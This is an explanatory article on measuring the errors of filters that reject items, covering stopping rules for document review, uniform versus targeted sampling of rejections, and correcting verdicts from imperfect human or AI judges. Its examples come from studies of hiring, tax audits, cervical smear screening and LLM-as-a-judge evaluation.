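Courts have not settled how high recall must be. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that federal courts have rarely defined a successful search. The court in the *Uber* litigation, for example, made the parties disclose recall but set no minimum. Validation methods are also still in dispute. In a *Joint Status Report* filed in July 2026, the parties to another lawsuit asked the judge to choose between theirs.

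### Stopping rules in systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question. Software ranks the search results by likely relevance, and reviewers read down the list until they stop and reject the rest unread. The usual benchmark is a recall of at least 95%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a survey of published reviews. The survey found 96 reviews that rejected records this way, and 57 of them did not report their stopping rule.

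One simple rule is to estimate the number of relevant studies from an initial random sample and stop after finding that many. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of 5 relevant studies in a sample of 100, which gives an estimate of 500 in a collection of 10,000. The exact confidence interval runs from 164 to 1,128, so a reviewer who stops at 500 might have found fewer than half. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods on 81 collections that people had screened in full. The sample-based rule missed its recall target in about half of the runs. Another popular rule, stopping after a long run of irrelevant records, averaged only about 35% recall.

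*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) introduced the only method that never missed its recall target. Reviewers assume that recall is still below the target, calculate how many relevant records must then remain, and use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the chance of finding as few relevant records as they did. They stop screening when that chance falls below 5%.

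Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant records and 5,000 records remain unread. If recall is below 95%, there are at least 201 relevant records in total, so at least 11 are still unread. The reviewers would have to read about 1,190 randomly chosen unread records without finding a relevant one to make recall below 95% implausible. If recall is below 80%, at least 48 relevant records are still unread, so reading about 300 without finding one would be enough.

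This certainty requires extra reading. In Repke and colleagues' tests, reviewers using the method reached their target and then read another 23% to 37% of the remaining records, on average, before stopping. Müller-Hansen is an author of both papers. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that in earlier tests the method fell short of 95% recall in 0.59% of runs and saved an average of only 17% of the work.

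Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, measure recall directly by sampling the whole collection at random until they have a set number of relevant documents, then checking how many of these the main review finds. If the review finds all of 14 such documents, its recall is at least 80% with 95% confidence, because the chance of this at a lower recall is less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 30 known documents, the review can miss two and still meet this standard, and with 50 it can miss five. A filter's owner can do the same by sampling items before the filter screens them, but finding enough deserving items can take a lot of reviewing. In one collection where 0.24% of documents were relevant, finding each relevant document meant reviewing about 410 irrelevant ones, so finding 14 would mean reviewing more than 5,700.

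Lewis and colleagues also warn against repeating a test until it passes. Lawyers often sample the discards, resume the review if they find anything relevant, and then sample again. If 1% of the discards are relevant each time, a sample of 300 has only a 5% chance of containing no relevant documents, but there is a 22% chance that at least one of five such samples will contain none. An owner who plans five checks can correct for this by allowing each one a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the sample from 299 to 459 per check.

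High recall is not always necessary. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, looked at 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. They stopped each review once the interval around its estimate lay entirely on one side of a chosen threshold. The reviews had found only 31% to 42% of the relevant studies on average, but 93% to 97% of the reviews reached the same conclusion as the full evidence. Stopping early works here because a missing study often barely changes an average. This does not help a filter's owner who cares about each applicant wrongly turned away.

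### A recent check of an AI filter

In *TensorBound*, Li, Sha and Chen (2026) used language models to search 7,509 public records for one kind of bug in the software that compiles and runs AI models. The language models kept 780 records and excluded 6,729. Two people then judged a random sample of 600 excluded records without seeing the language models' decisions. They found that four had been wrongly excluded, an elusion of 0.67%. The researchers used these four only to estimate the filter's error and did not add them to the study.

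Four missed bugs in a sample of 600 exclusions implies about 45 among all the exclusions, with an exact hypergeometric interval of 14 to 111. People confirmed 264 bugs among the records the models kept, so the filter missed about 15% of all the bugs, with a range of 5% to 30%.

Before drawing the sample, Li and colleagues decided that the filter would pass if the sample contained at most 21 wrong rejections. That would show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of exclusions were correct. The filter passed easily, but the standard was too loose to protect recall. With 21 wrong rejections, the filter would still have passed despite an estimated miss rate of 47%, or about 236 missed bugs.

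The researchers drew the 600 records in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one wrong rejections. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have found no wrong rejections, although up to about 100 bugs could still have been missing.

### From aim to number of slots

The table gives the number of slots for each aim, assuming the pool is much larger than the sample. The rate in the first column is either an elusion rate the owner wants to rule out or a group's share of rejections.

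| Rate | Rule out this elusion, if no sampled item is a wrong rejection | See at least one member of the group (95% chance) | See 30 members on average | See 30 members if the owner can list the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 | 600 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 299 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 29,956 | 300,000 | 30 |

As the elusion rate falls, the number of slots needed to rule it out quickly becomes impractical. An owner with 50 slots a month would need 50 years to rule out a rate of 0.01%, and rare misconduct in AI transcripts may be even less common.

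Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give a way to recognize when checking isn't worthwhile. They calculate the value of knowing the answer for certain, since no sample can be worth more. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 2% chance that the filter has a certain fault, and fixing it would save 500 units of value. Certainty is then worth at most 10 units. If each slot uses up 0.1 units, the owner should reserve no more than 100 slots, and a clean sample of 100 can't rule out an elusion below about 3%. If the suspected fault affects only 0.1% of rejections, no worthwhile uniform sample can rule it out. The owner would have to find a way to list the items most likely to be affected, or decide without the answer.

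## Choosing which rejected items get the slots

An owner who can't review a large enough uniform sample can use targeted exploration, which gives slots to the items most likely to have been wrongly rejected. This finds more mistakes per slot, but the share of mistakes among the chosen items doesn't show how common mistakes are among the rest.

### Uniform and stratified samples

A uniform sample requires only a complete list of rejected items and a random number generator. If elusion is 1%, about 99 of every 100 slots go to items the filter was right to reject. The sample can still catch any kind of mistake, including kinds nobody suspected, but it will usually miss rare ones.

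*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) criticizes random picks because they may select transactions the fraud model is confident about. This is partly an advantage for a filter's owner, because the filter's confident mistakes are hard to find any other way.

The owner can also stratify the pool by the filter's score. Suppose a filter rejected 10,000 items, and 10% of the 1,000 just below the cut-off deserved to pass, as did 0.5% of the other 9,000. The total number of wrong rejections is then 145, and the owner tries to estimate that number with 300 slots.

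| Slots near the cut-off | Slots elsewhere | Wrong rejections found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (uniform sample) | 270 | 4.4 | 68 |
| 100 | 200 | 11 | 53 |
| 300 | 0 | 30 | No estimate for the other 9,000 |

The second row is better than the first in both respects. To estimate the total, the owner counts each sampled item near the cut-off as 10 items (1,000 / 100) and each of the others as 45 (9,000 / 200). The most precise division gives each part slots in proportion to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is its size and *p* its elusion. Here the values are 300 and 635, so the slots are split about one to two. The owner has to guess *p* at first, but a bad guess only makes the estimate less precise, not biased. Instead of dividing the items into parts, the owner can make the chance of selection fall smoothly as the score gets worse, as a payment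 company has done with card transactions.

### Picking only the borderline cases

Putting every slot near the cut-off, as in the last row of the table, is a form of uncertainty sampling. It requires only the filter's scores and is a good way to learn whether the cut-off is slightly too strict, but it misses any item that the filter wrongly scored very low.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call such confident errors "unknown unknowns". In their example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color separates the two perfectly in these pictures, so the model confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Checking the pictures the model is least sure about would not reveal this error.

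### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule ranks items by how good they could plausibly be:

UCB score = predicted value + *α* × standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the prediction is, and the multiple *α* sets how much that uncertainty adds to the score. Suppose one applicant has a predicted success rate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.02, and another has 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10. If *α* is 1, their scores are 0.32 and 0.35, so the second applicant gets the slot. If *α* were below 0.625, the first would get it.

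If the owner tries more applicants like the second and the prediction stays at 0.25 while the standard error falls to 0.05, the second applicant's score drops to 0.30 and the first ranks higher again. UCB therefore gives a group less priority as its standard error shrinks, so nobody has to decide when to stop exploring it.

UCB requires a model that estimates its own uncertainty well. An item that the model rejects confidently but wrongly gets almost no bonus, so UCB can miss it too. UCB may also use slots on items that are hard to predict. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated the selection of tax audits using American tax records from 2006 to 2014. Their UCB rule selected people with higher incomes than those selected by a rule that picked the largest predicted underpayments, but it recovered no more money. They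 suggest that the model's errors were larger for high incomes, and that the UCB rule couldn't separate random variation from uncertainty that more audits would reduce.

Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a fixed bonus. For each item, the owner draws one value at random from the model's range of plausible values, and the item with the highest draw gets the slot. If the errors in the example follow a normal distribution, the second applicant gets the slot about 31% of the time. UCB with *α* at 1 always gives that applicant the slot.

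This randomness helps with measurement because the owner can simulate the draw thousands of times to estimate each item's propensity, which is its probability of getting a slot, and use it to weight the results. UCB gives each item a propensity of either 0 or 1, so the items it picks can't represent the rest. But Thompson sampling can give a confidently rejected item a propensity so close to 0 that it never gets a slot in practice.

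### A test on job applications

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares UCB with an ordinary model and with human recruiters. The data cover 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters chose about 5% of applicants for an interview without meeting them first, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The study measures an applicant's quality by whether the company would hire them after an interview.

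The ordinary model was a logistic regression that used applicants' education, work history and demographics. Li and colleagues trained it on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the company interviewed. The UCB model started with the same predictions and added 1.96 times a bonus for unusual applicants. The bonus depended on how far an applicant's features were from the average in the training data, with more weight on features that rarely varied in that data. Both models then screened 39,947 later applications in batches of 100 and retrained after each batch. They picked as many people as the recruiters had.

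| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | UCB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The UCB model picked more of them partly because they were rare in the training data. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, Black and Hispanic people fell to 14% of its picks, still above the recruiters' figure.

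The demographic shares are simple counts, but the hiring rates are harder to estimate because the company never interviewed most of the people the models picked. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

The simplest comparison looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences, then took the half of the interviewed applicants that each method ranked highest. The company had hired 17% of the applicants selected only by the UCB model and 6% of those selected only by the model imitating the recruiters. These are real outcomes, but they leave out everyone the recruiters turned away.

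To include those people, Li and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting, which weights each observed item by one divided by its propensity. An interviewed applicant of a type recruiters seldom chose therefore stood for many similar applicants who weren't interviewed. This produced the estimates of 27% and 32%. The method works only if the recruiters didn't rely on information missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw little more than the recorded fields.

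The third method compared strict and lenient recruiters, using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. The company hired strict recruiters' picks no more often than lenient recruiters' picks, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting hidden quality. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. This 2.2-point difference supports the UCB model, but only weakly, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points.

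The study used old records, so the UCB model could learn only from applicants the company had already interviewed. If the model picked 50 theater majors and the company had interviewed five of them, the model learned from those five. This made it learn more slowly than it would have in real use, so the study couldn't properly measure the main benefit of exploration, which is better decisions later. The propensities also had to be estimated from past human behavior, whereas the owner of a real reserve sets them and knows them exactly.

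The gap between 32% and 27% suggests that exploring led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews, 16% fewer than the ordinary model made. The UCB model still did much better than the recruiters, so a company that switched from recruiters to UCB could explore and hire more people at the same time. The size of the loss is uncertain, because Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models' hiring rates over the course of the study, and the estimates were nearly identical by the end.

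The five-point gap also applies to a company that uses UCB for every interview. The total loss from a small reserve would be smaller, but the loss per slot might be larger than the gap suggests. The UCB model's picks include people the ordinary model would also have chosen, and a reserve would contain only people the ordinary model rejected.

Li and colleagues used a simulation to show what a company might gain from exploration. They made one group of applicants steadily better until the company would hire every member it interviewed. The UCB model detected the change sooner than the ordinary model, especially when the ordinary model rarely picked that group. The ordinary model eventually caught up. Real groups seldom change this much, but the simulation suggests that exploration is most valuable when the population is changing.

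Li and colleagues also tested an ordinary model with racial quotas, which required its selections to match the applicant pool's racial makeup within each batch of 100. Its estimated hiring rate was only about 10%. They think this was because the quotas forced it to pick minority applicants even when a batch had no strong ones. An owner who reserves slots for particular groups should therefore probably fill them over a longer period.

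### Novelty and groups of similar mistakes

Another approach is to pick items unlike anything in the filter's training data. This can find kinds of items that the filter was never trained to judge. It requires access to the training data, which the owner of a purchased filter may not have. Many of the strangest items may be spam or broken files, and wrongly rejected items that look ordinary get no slots.

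Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a different way to find confident mistakes. Their method groups the items the model was confident about by similar features and confidence, then checks one random item from each group. After that, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest UCB score, based on the mistakes found there so far, and checks another random item from it.

They tested this on the cat and dog pictures, checking 20% of the pictures that the model confidently labeled as cats. The method did better than random selection, two novelty rules and picking the least confident cases. It often checked white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and rarely checked white cats, which the training data included.

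The method works only if mistakes cluster together and the recorded features can describe the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, it can do no better than a blind search. The test favored the method because the researchers created the clusters themselves by removing certain pictures from the training data. Owners can still apply the idea by giving the next few targeted slots to similar items when a random slot reveals a wrong rejection.

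### A second opinion on cervical smears

An owner can also pick rejected items that do well on a measure the filter ignores. For example, a filter that scores résumés by degrees and job titles will reject a self-taught programmer, but a short coding test might show that the programmer is good. This works best if the second measure and the filter make different mistakes, because it misses items that both undervalue.

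Cervical cancer screening tests this idea on a large scale. A technologist examines a smear of cells under a microscope, and a patient whose slide looks normal usually gets no follow-up, so a missed abnormality is like a wrong rejection. American rules in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* (2026) make laboratories review at least 10% of the cases that technologists read as negative. The review must include both cases chosen at random from the laboratory's whole caseload and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The laboratory must finish the review before reporting the results, so the patient benefits from any correction.

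In *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997) tested a machine that picks the slides for this review. The machine scores each slide by how likely it is to be abnormal and selects roughly the top 10%. Technologists at six centers rescreened all 14,914 slides in the study, so the researchers could compare the machine's selection with a random 10%. Missed abnormalities were three to five times as common in the machine's selection as in the random one. The lead author worked for the machine's maker, and the rescreening technologists may have missed some abnormalities themselves.

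This is a large improvement, but the machine's 10% contained only 35% of all the missed abnormalities, and 52% of those that were low-grade lesions or more serious. The machine had also scored the rest as fairly normal. The researchers knew this only because technologists had rescreened every slide, which a laboratory wouldn't normally do.

Suppose 100 of a laboratory's 10,000 negative slides contain missed abnormalities. A random sample of 1,000 slides would include about 10 of these, while the 1,000 selected by the machine would include 35. If the laboratory assumed the machine's selection was typical, it would estimate 350 missed abnormalities instead of 100.

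If the machine's selection contained only 20 misses the next year, the technologists might have improved and missed only 57 in total, or they might still have missed 100 while the machine got worse at finding them. The laboratory could not tell which from the machine's selection alone, however many years it used it. A random 1,000 would contain about 6 misses in the first case and 10 in the second, so several years of random samples could distinguish the two, though one year's might not.

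Targeted selection can also cause errors in a filter trained on the results. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the insurance claims most likely to be fraudulent can keep a model from learning the true pattern of fraud. Picking claims purely at random tends to find little fraud, because fraud is rare. The paper also describes a compromise that favors suspicious claims but keeps some randomness.

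### Measuring and finding with the same slots

The US Internal Revenue Service audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately targets suspicious returns to recover money. Henderson and colleagues used the random audits to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. In their simulation, each selection rule picked 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and also had to estimate the average underpayment.

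| How the rule picked returns | Money recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| UCB | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction (estimate from the model) | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The same audits (estimate from the random 10% only) | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
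| Known chances that rise with predicted underpayment | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

All the rules except the fully random one recovered similar amounts, given the uncertainty in the results. Adding some randomness therefore cost little, and UCB had no clear advantage over simply following the predictions. The random 10% reduced the bias of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. But 10% was only about 60 audits a year, too few to give a precise estimate on their own. (That estimate is unbiased in theory, and the 4.3% in the table comes from the small sample.)

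Henderson and colleagues designed Adaptive Bin Sampling, the rule in the fifth row. It sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, picks a bin at random, favoring the riskier bins, and then picks a return uniformly at random from that bin. Because each return's chance of being picked is known, inverse propensity weighting gives an unbiased estimate. This version recovered 3.2 times as much money as fully random audits, but its estimate varied 1.7 times as much.

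A filter's owner could use a similar design if slots are too scarce to set some aside purely for measurement. The design requires accurate records of every propensity, and a single mistake found in a low-propensity bin can change the estimate a lot. Two separate samples are easier to run and explain.

### Limiting the cost of bad picks

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, provide a way to explore without exceeding a fixed rate of bad acceptances. Their method makes ordinary decisions about kinds of applicants whose outcomes it has seen often enough, and explores among the others. The number of exploration slots is

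slots = ordinary acceptances × (overall limit − ordinary limit) / (1 − overall limit)

Suppose a lender allows 15% of all its loans to go bad but holds its ordinary loans to a 10% default rate. If it makes 850 ordinary loans, it can also make 50 exploratory ones. Even if all 50 default, along with 85 of the ordinary loans, 135 of the 900 loans go bad, which is exactly 15%.

The lender can fill these slots uniformly at random or favor applicants its model rates as promising, as long as everyone in the unexplored part has some chance of getting one. For example, it could give promising applicants a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.2, so that a promising applicant is five times as likely to get a slot. It can also raise the chances of groups with few recorded outcomes.

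Keswani and colleagues tested the method on census-style records of about 251,000 Californians, treating people with incomes above $50,000 as good borrowers. Average revenue per round ranged from 71,500 to 74,700 across versions of the method, compared with 71,100 for a model that didn't deliberately explore and 75,700 for one trained on everyone's outcomes. The standard errors for the exploring versions were about 12,000, so these figures don't show that exploration raised revenue, but they do suggest that it cost little under this limit.

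### Dividing the reserve

Most owners should split the reserve into a uniform part for measuring the filter's errors and a targeted part for finding wrong rejections. The table shows the trade-off for 400 slots, assuming that elusion is 1% and that targeted slots find mistakes at 3.5 times the random rate, about what the smear trial found.

| Uniform slots | Targeted slots | Wrong rejections found, on average | Elusion ruled out if the uniform slots contain no mistakes |
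|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 4 | 0.75% |
| 300 | 100 | 6.5 | 0.99% |
| 200 | 200 | 9 | 1.49% |
| 100 | 300 | 11.5 | 2.95% |
| 0 | 400 | 14 | None |

The owner should set the size of the uniform part first, based on the lowest elusion that would justify changing the filter. If that threshold is 1%, about 300 slots should be uniform and the rest can be targeted. If it is 3%, 100 uniform slots are enough. An owner with no threshold in mind could start with an even split. This raises the standard error of the elusion estimate by only about 41% compared with a fully uniform reserve, and the targeted half finds at least half as many mistakes as a fully targeted reserve would.

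The owner should draw the uniform sample first, from all the rejected items. If the owner removes the targeted picks first, the uniform sample covers only the remaining items, which probably contain fewer mistakes. An item that both methods select can count toward both parts. The owner should also record which method selected each item, because simply averaging the two parts would overstate elusion.

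The targeted part can use more than one rule, since each rule misses different mistakes. Half of it could go to items just below the cut-off and half to items that score well on a measure the filter ignores. The owner can then compare each rule with the uniform part, and should replace any rule that finds mistakes no more often than random selection does.

The uniform part should run in every period, even while the targeted picks are still finding mistakes. Otherwise, the targeted slots can keep finding one familiar kind of mistake for years while another goes unnoticed. *FunnelAL* (2026), a method for finding examples of one kind of item in a large collection, starts with the items most likely to be of that kind. It begins to explore only when fewer than 70% of its recent picks, averaged over three batches, turn out to be right. Delaying exploration this way makes sense when the searcher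 already knows what to look for.

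## Getting a reliable verdict on the items let through

After filling the slots, the owner has to find out which of the items in them deserved to pass. This judgment is the verdict, and errors in it carry over into the estimate of elusion. A verdict can come from a real outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, an experiment replicated or a reported exploit worked, or from a second opinion, such as another reviewer's reading of a rejected paper. Real outcomes are usually better evidence, but they take longer and cost more.

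*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' scores for 43 language-processing research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. A language model generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Reviewers first scored the written ideas from 1 to 10. Researchers then spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out, and expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The average overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the language model's ideas, and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the experts' ideas. The experts' final lead was not statistically significant, so their ideas may not have been better, but the first reviewers had clearly overrated the language model's ideas.

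Each project cost about $2,660 in pay, compared with $50 for a review, so getting one outcome cost as much as about 50 reviews. The outcome was still partly a matter of opinion, because reviewers had to score the finished work.

Real outcomes can also mislead. A good borrower may default after losing a job, and a clumsy attempt at an exploit may fail even though the vulnerability is real. Delay makes the results less useful, too. If it takes a year to learn whether a loan will default and the owner retrains the filter every three months, the results apply to a filter that is several versions out of date.

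Second opinions are faster but can be very noisy. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, two committees independently reviewed the same 882 submissions. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If a second reviewer likes a rejected paper, the filter may have made a mistake, or reviewers may just disagree about that paper.

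A compromise is to get a second opinion on every item in the reserve and a real outcome for some of them. The outcomes also show how accurate the opinions are.

### When the second look misses more than the first

Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, used a clinical trial with 25,124 slides to evaluate the rechecks of negative cervical smears that American laboratories must perform. Routine manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. It found only 11 abnormal slides and cut the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1%.

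The first reader has probably caught the obvious cases, so the abnormal slides that reach the second reader are the hard ones. The second reader also sees few of them. If a laboratory rescreens 10% of its negative slides and catches 27% of the abnormal ones among them, it corrects less than 3% of its first readers' misses.

If 11 slides were 27% of the total, there were about 41 to find. A laboratory that took the 11 as a full count of the first reader's mistakes would undercount them by a factor of almost four. It couldn't correct the count, because a slide that both readers missed looks the same in its records as a normal slide. Renshaw and colleagues conclude that rescreening cannot be used to calculate the first reader's miss rate, because the second reader misses too many abnormal slides and an ordinary laboratory cannot measure how many. Even the trial's figure of 73% is imprecise,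 because it is based on so few slides.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An owner who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct for them with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- The apparent rate is the share of sampled items that the judge calls deserving.
- Sensitivity is the share of deserving items that the judge calls deserving.
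- Specificity is the share of undeserving items that the judge calls undeserving.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this by adding up the deserving items that the judge recognizes and the undeserving ones that the judge wrongly approves:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction.

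Suppose a judge calls 6 of 300 sampled rejections deserving, an apparent rate of 2%. If the judge's sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.50, or 4%, because the judge found only half of the 12 deserving items. If specificity is instead 99%, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.49, or about 2%. About three of the six are then false alarms, and the judge missed about three deserving items.

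The table shows the corrected elusion for the same 6 out of 300. A sensitivity of 27% is what the smear rescreeners achieved.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 27% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0% |

Small changes in specificity matter because nearly all of the sampled items are undeserving. At 98% specificity, false alarms alone would produce six positive verdicts in 300 items. If specificity is lower, the formula gives a negative number, which means either the assumed error rates don't fit the sample or chance produced unusually few false alarms.

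Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge's uncorrected approval rate tends to be too high when deserving items are rare and too low when they are common. For a judge that wrongly approves 30% of undeserving items and wrongly rejects 10% of deserving ones, the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%. Such a judge would approve about 30% of the items let through even if none deserved it, so almost any filter would appear to be rejecting many deserving items.

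The correction fails if the judge is no better than chance, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable well before that point.

Correcting the judge's apparent defect rate also can't help when the judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. Correcting an apparent rate of zero never gives a positive number, whatever the gate's sensitivity.

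An owner who has measured the judge's sensitivity can still set an upper limit on elusion. If elusion is *e*, the chance that the judge finds nothing in *n* items is at most (1 − sensitivity × *e*)ⁿ. When the judge finds nothing in 300 items, the upper limit is about 1% for a perfect judge, 2% for one with 50% sensitivity, and 3.7% for one with 27% sensitivity. At 50% sensitivity, lowering the limit to 1% would take about 600 slots.

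### Measuring the judge

The owner can estimate sensitivity and specificity by seeding the queue with items whose correct verdict is already known from a real outcome or a very thorough review. These estimates are uncertain. If a judge recognizes 10 of 20 known deserving items, sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose the judge also gets 297 of 300 known undeserving items right. For the sample with 6 apparent wrong rejections out of 300, the interval for elusion then runs from 0% to about 7.5%. With a perfect judge, it would run from 0.7% to 4.3%.

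Removing the false alarms often takes less work than estimating how common they are. In the example, the owner can have someone carefully re-examine the six items that the judge called deserving, which is far less work than judging 300 known cases. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar step, a skeptical second check that confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected defects. After such a check, specificity is close to 100% and the main unknown is sensitivity, so most of the seeded cases should be deserving ones.

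Seeded cases should come from items that the filter rejected. In the smear study, readers missed less than a quarter of abnormal slides on first screening, but 73% on rescreening. A laboratory that measured its readers on ordinary slides would assume a sensitivity of at least 75% and raise an apparent rate of 2% to at most 2.7%, when the correct rate would be about 7.4%.

Researchers have the same difficulty with AI judges. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model that judged whether items from different reviews were similar correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but none of the pairs used to measure the rates did. The researchers call the assumption that the rates also apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

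Having a second person judge the same items independently is another way to estimate sensitivity. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people checked the same 80 conversations without seeing the automated scores or each other's answers. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common. If their mistakes are unrelated and the defects are real, the second person's sensitivity is about 8/15, or 53%, and the conversations contain about 9 / 0.53 = 17 defects. If some defects are hard for everyone to see, the true number is higher.

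Two AI judges are likely to make related mistakes. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores for papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. An AI judge may also share an AI filter's preferences. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human and AI reviewers gave human-written proposals similar scores, but the AI reviewers rated AI-written proposals about one point higher than the humans did. If a filter with this preference rejected good human-written proposals, a similar AI judge might agree, and the reserve would seem to confirm the filter's decisions.

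### Hiding the filter's decision

Human reviewers can also copy the filter's judgments. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés of similar quality. Without AI recommendations, they chose white and nonwhite candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favored one group, they favored that group up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, they did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

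Expertise reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Training in AI may not remove it either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones.

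A reviewer who knows that an item comes from the reserve also knows that the filter rejected it, which works like a recommendation to reject it again. The owner should therefore hide the item's score and source and mix it with ordinary cases. The *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia required this in a lawsuit brought by peanut farmers. The parties had to combine 300 documents marked relevant with a sample of up to 2,500 marked irrelevant, then give them to an expert attorney without showing where each came from or how earlier reviewers had marked it.

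This was not perfectly blind. The 2,500 discarded documents would make up almost nine-tenths of the mix, so an attorney who knew the protocol could guess that any given document had probably been marked irrelevant. The order also allowed the expert to be someone who had worked on the original review and might remember some documents. An owner can avoid both problems by adding more accepted items and using new judges.

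Hiding the filter's output can also make judges miss errors. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, had people look for product errors in AI-generated video ads. One reviewer marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes when the screen showed an AI's findings. Two weeks later, with the findings hidden, the same reviewer marked only 19% of the same scenes. The AI's findings may have led the reviewer to mark scenes that were fine, or they may have pointed out real errors that are easy to overlook. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed, because they had no independent labels showing which of those scenes contained errors.

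Fatigue was probably part of the problem. With the findings hidden, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. Judges should work in short sessions, with reserve items spread randomly through them. Seeded cases can show whether attention is fading, unless they are so obvious that even a tired judge would catch them.

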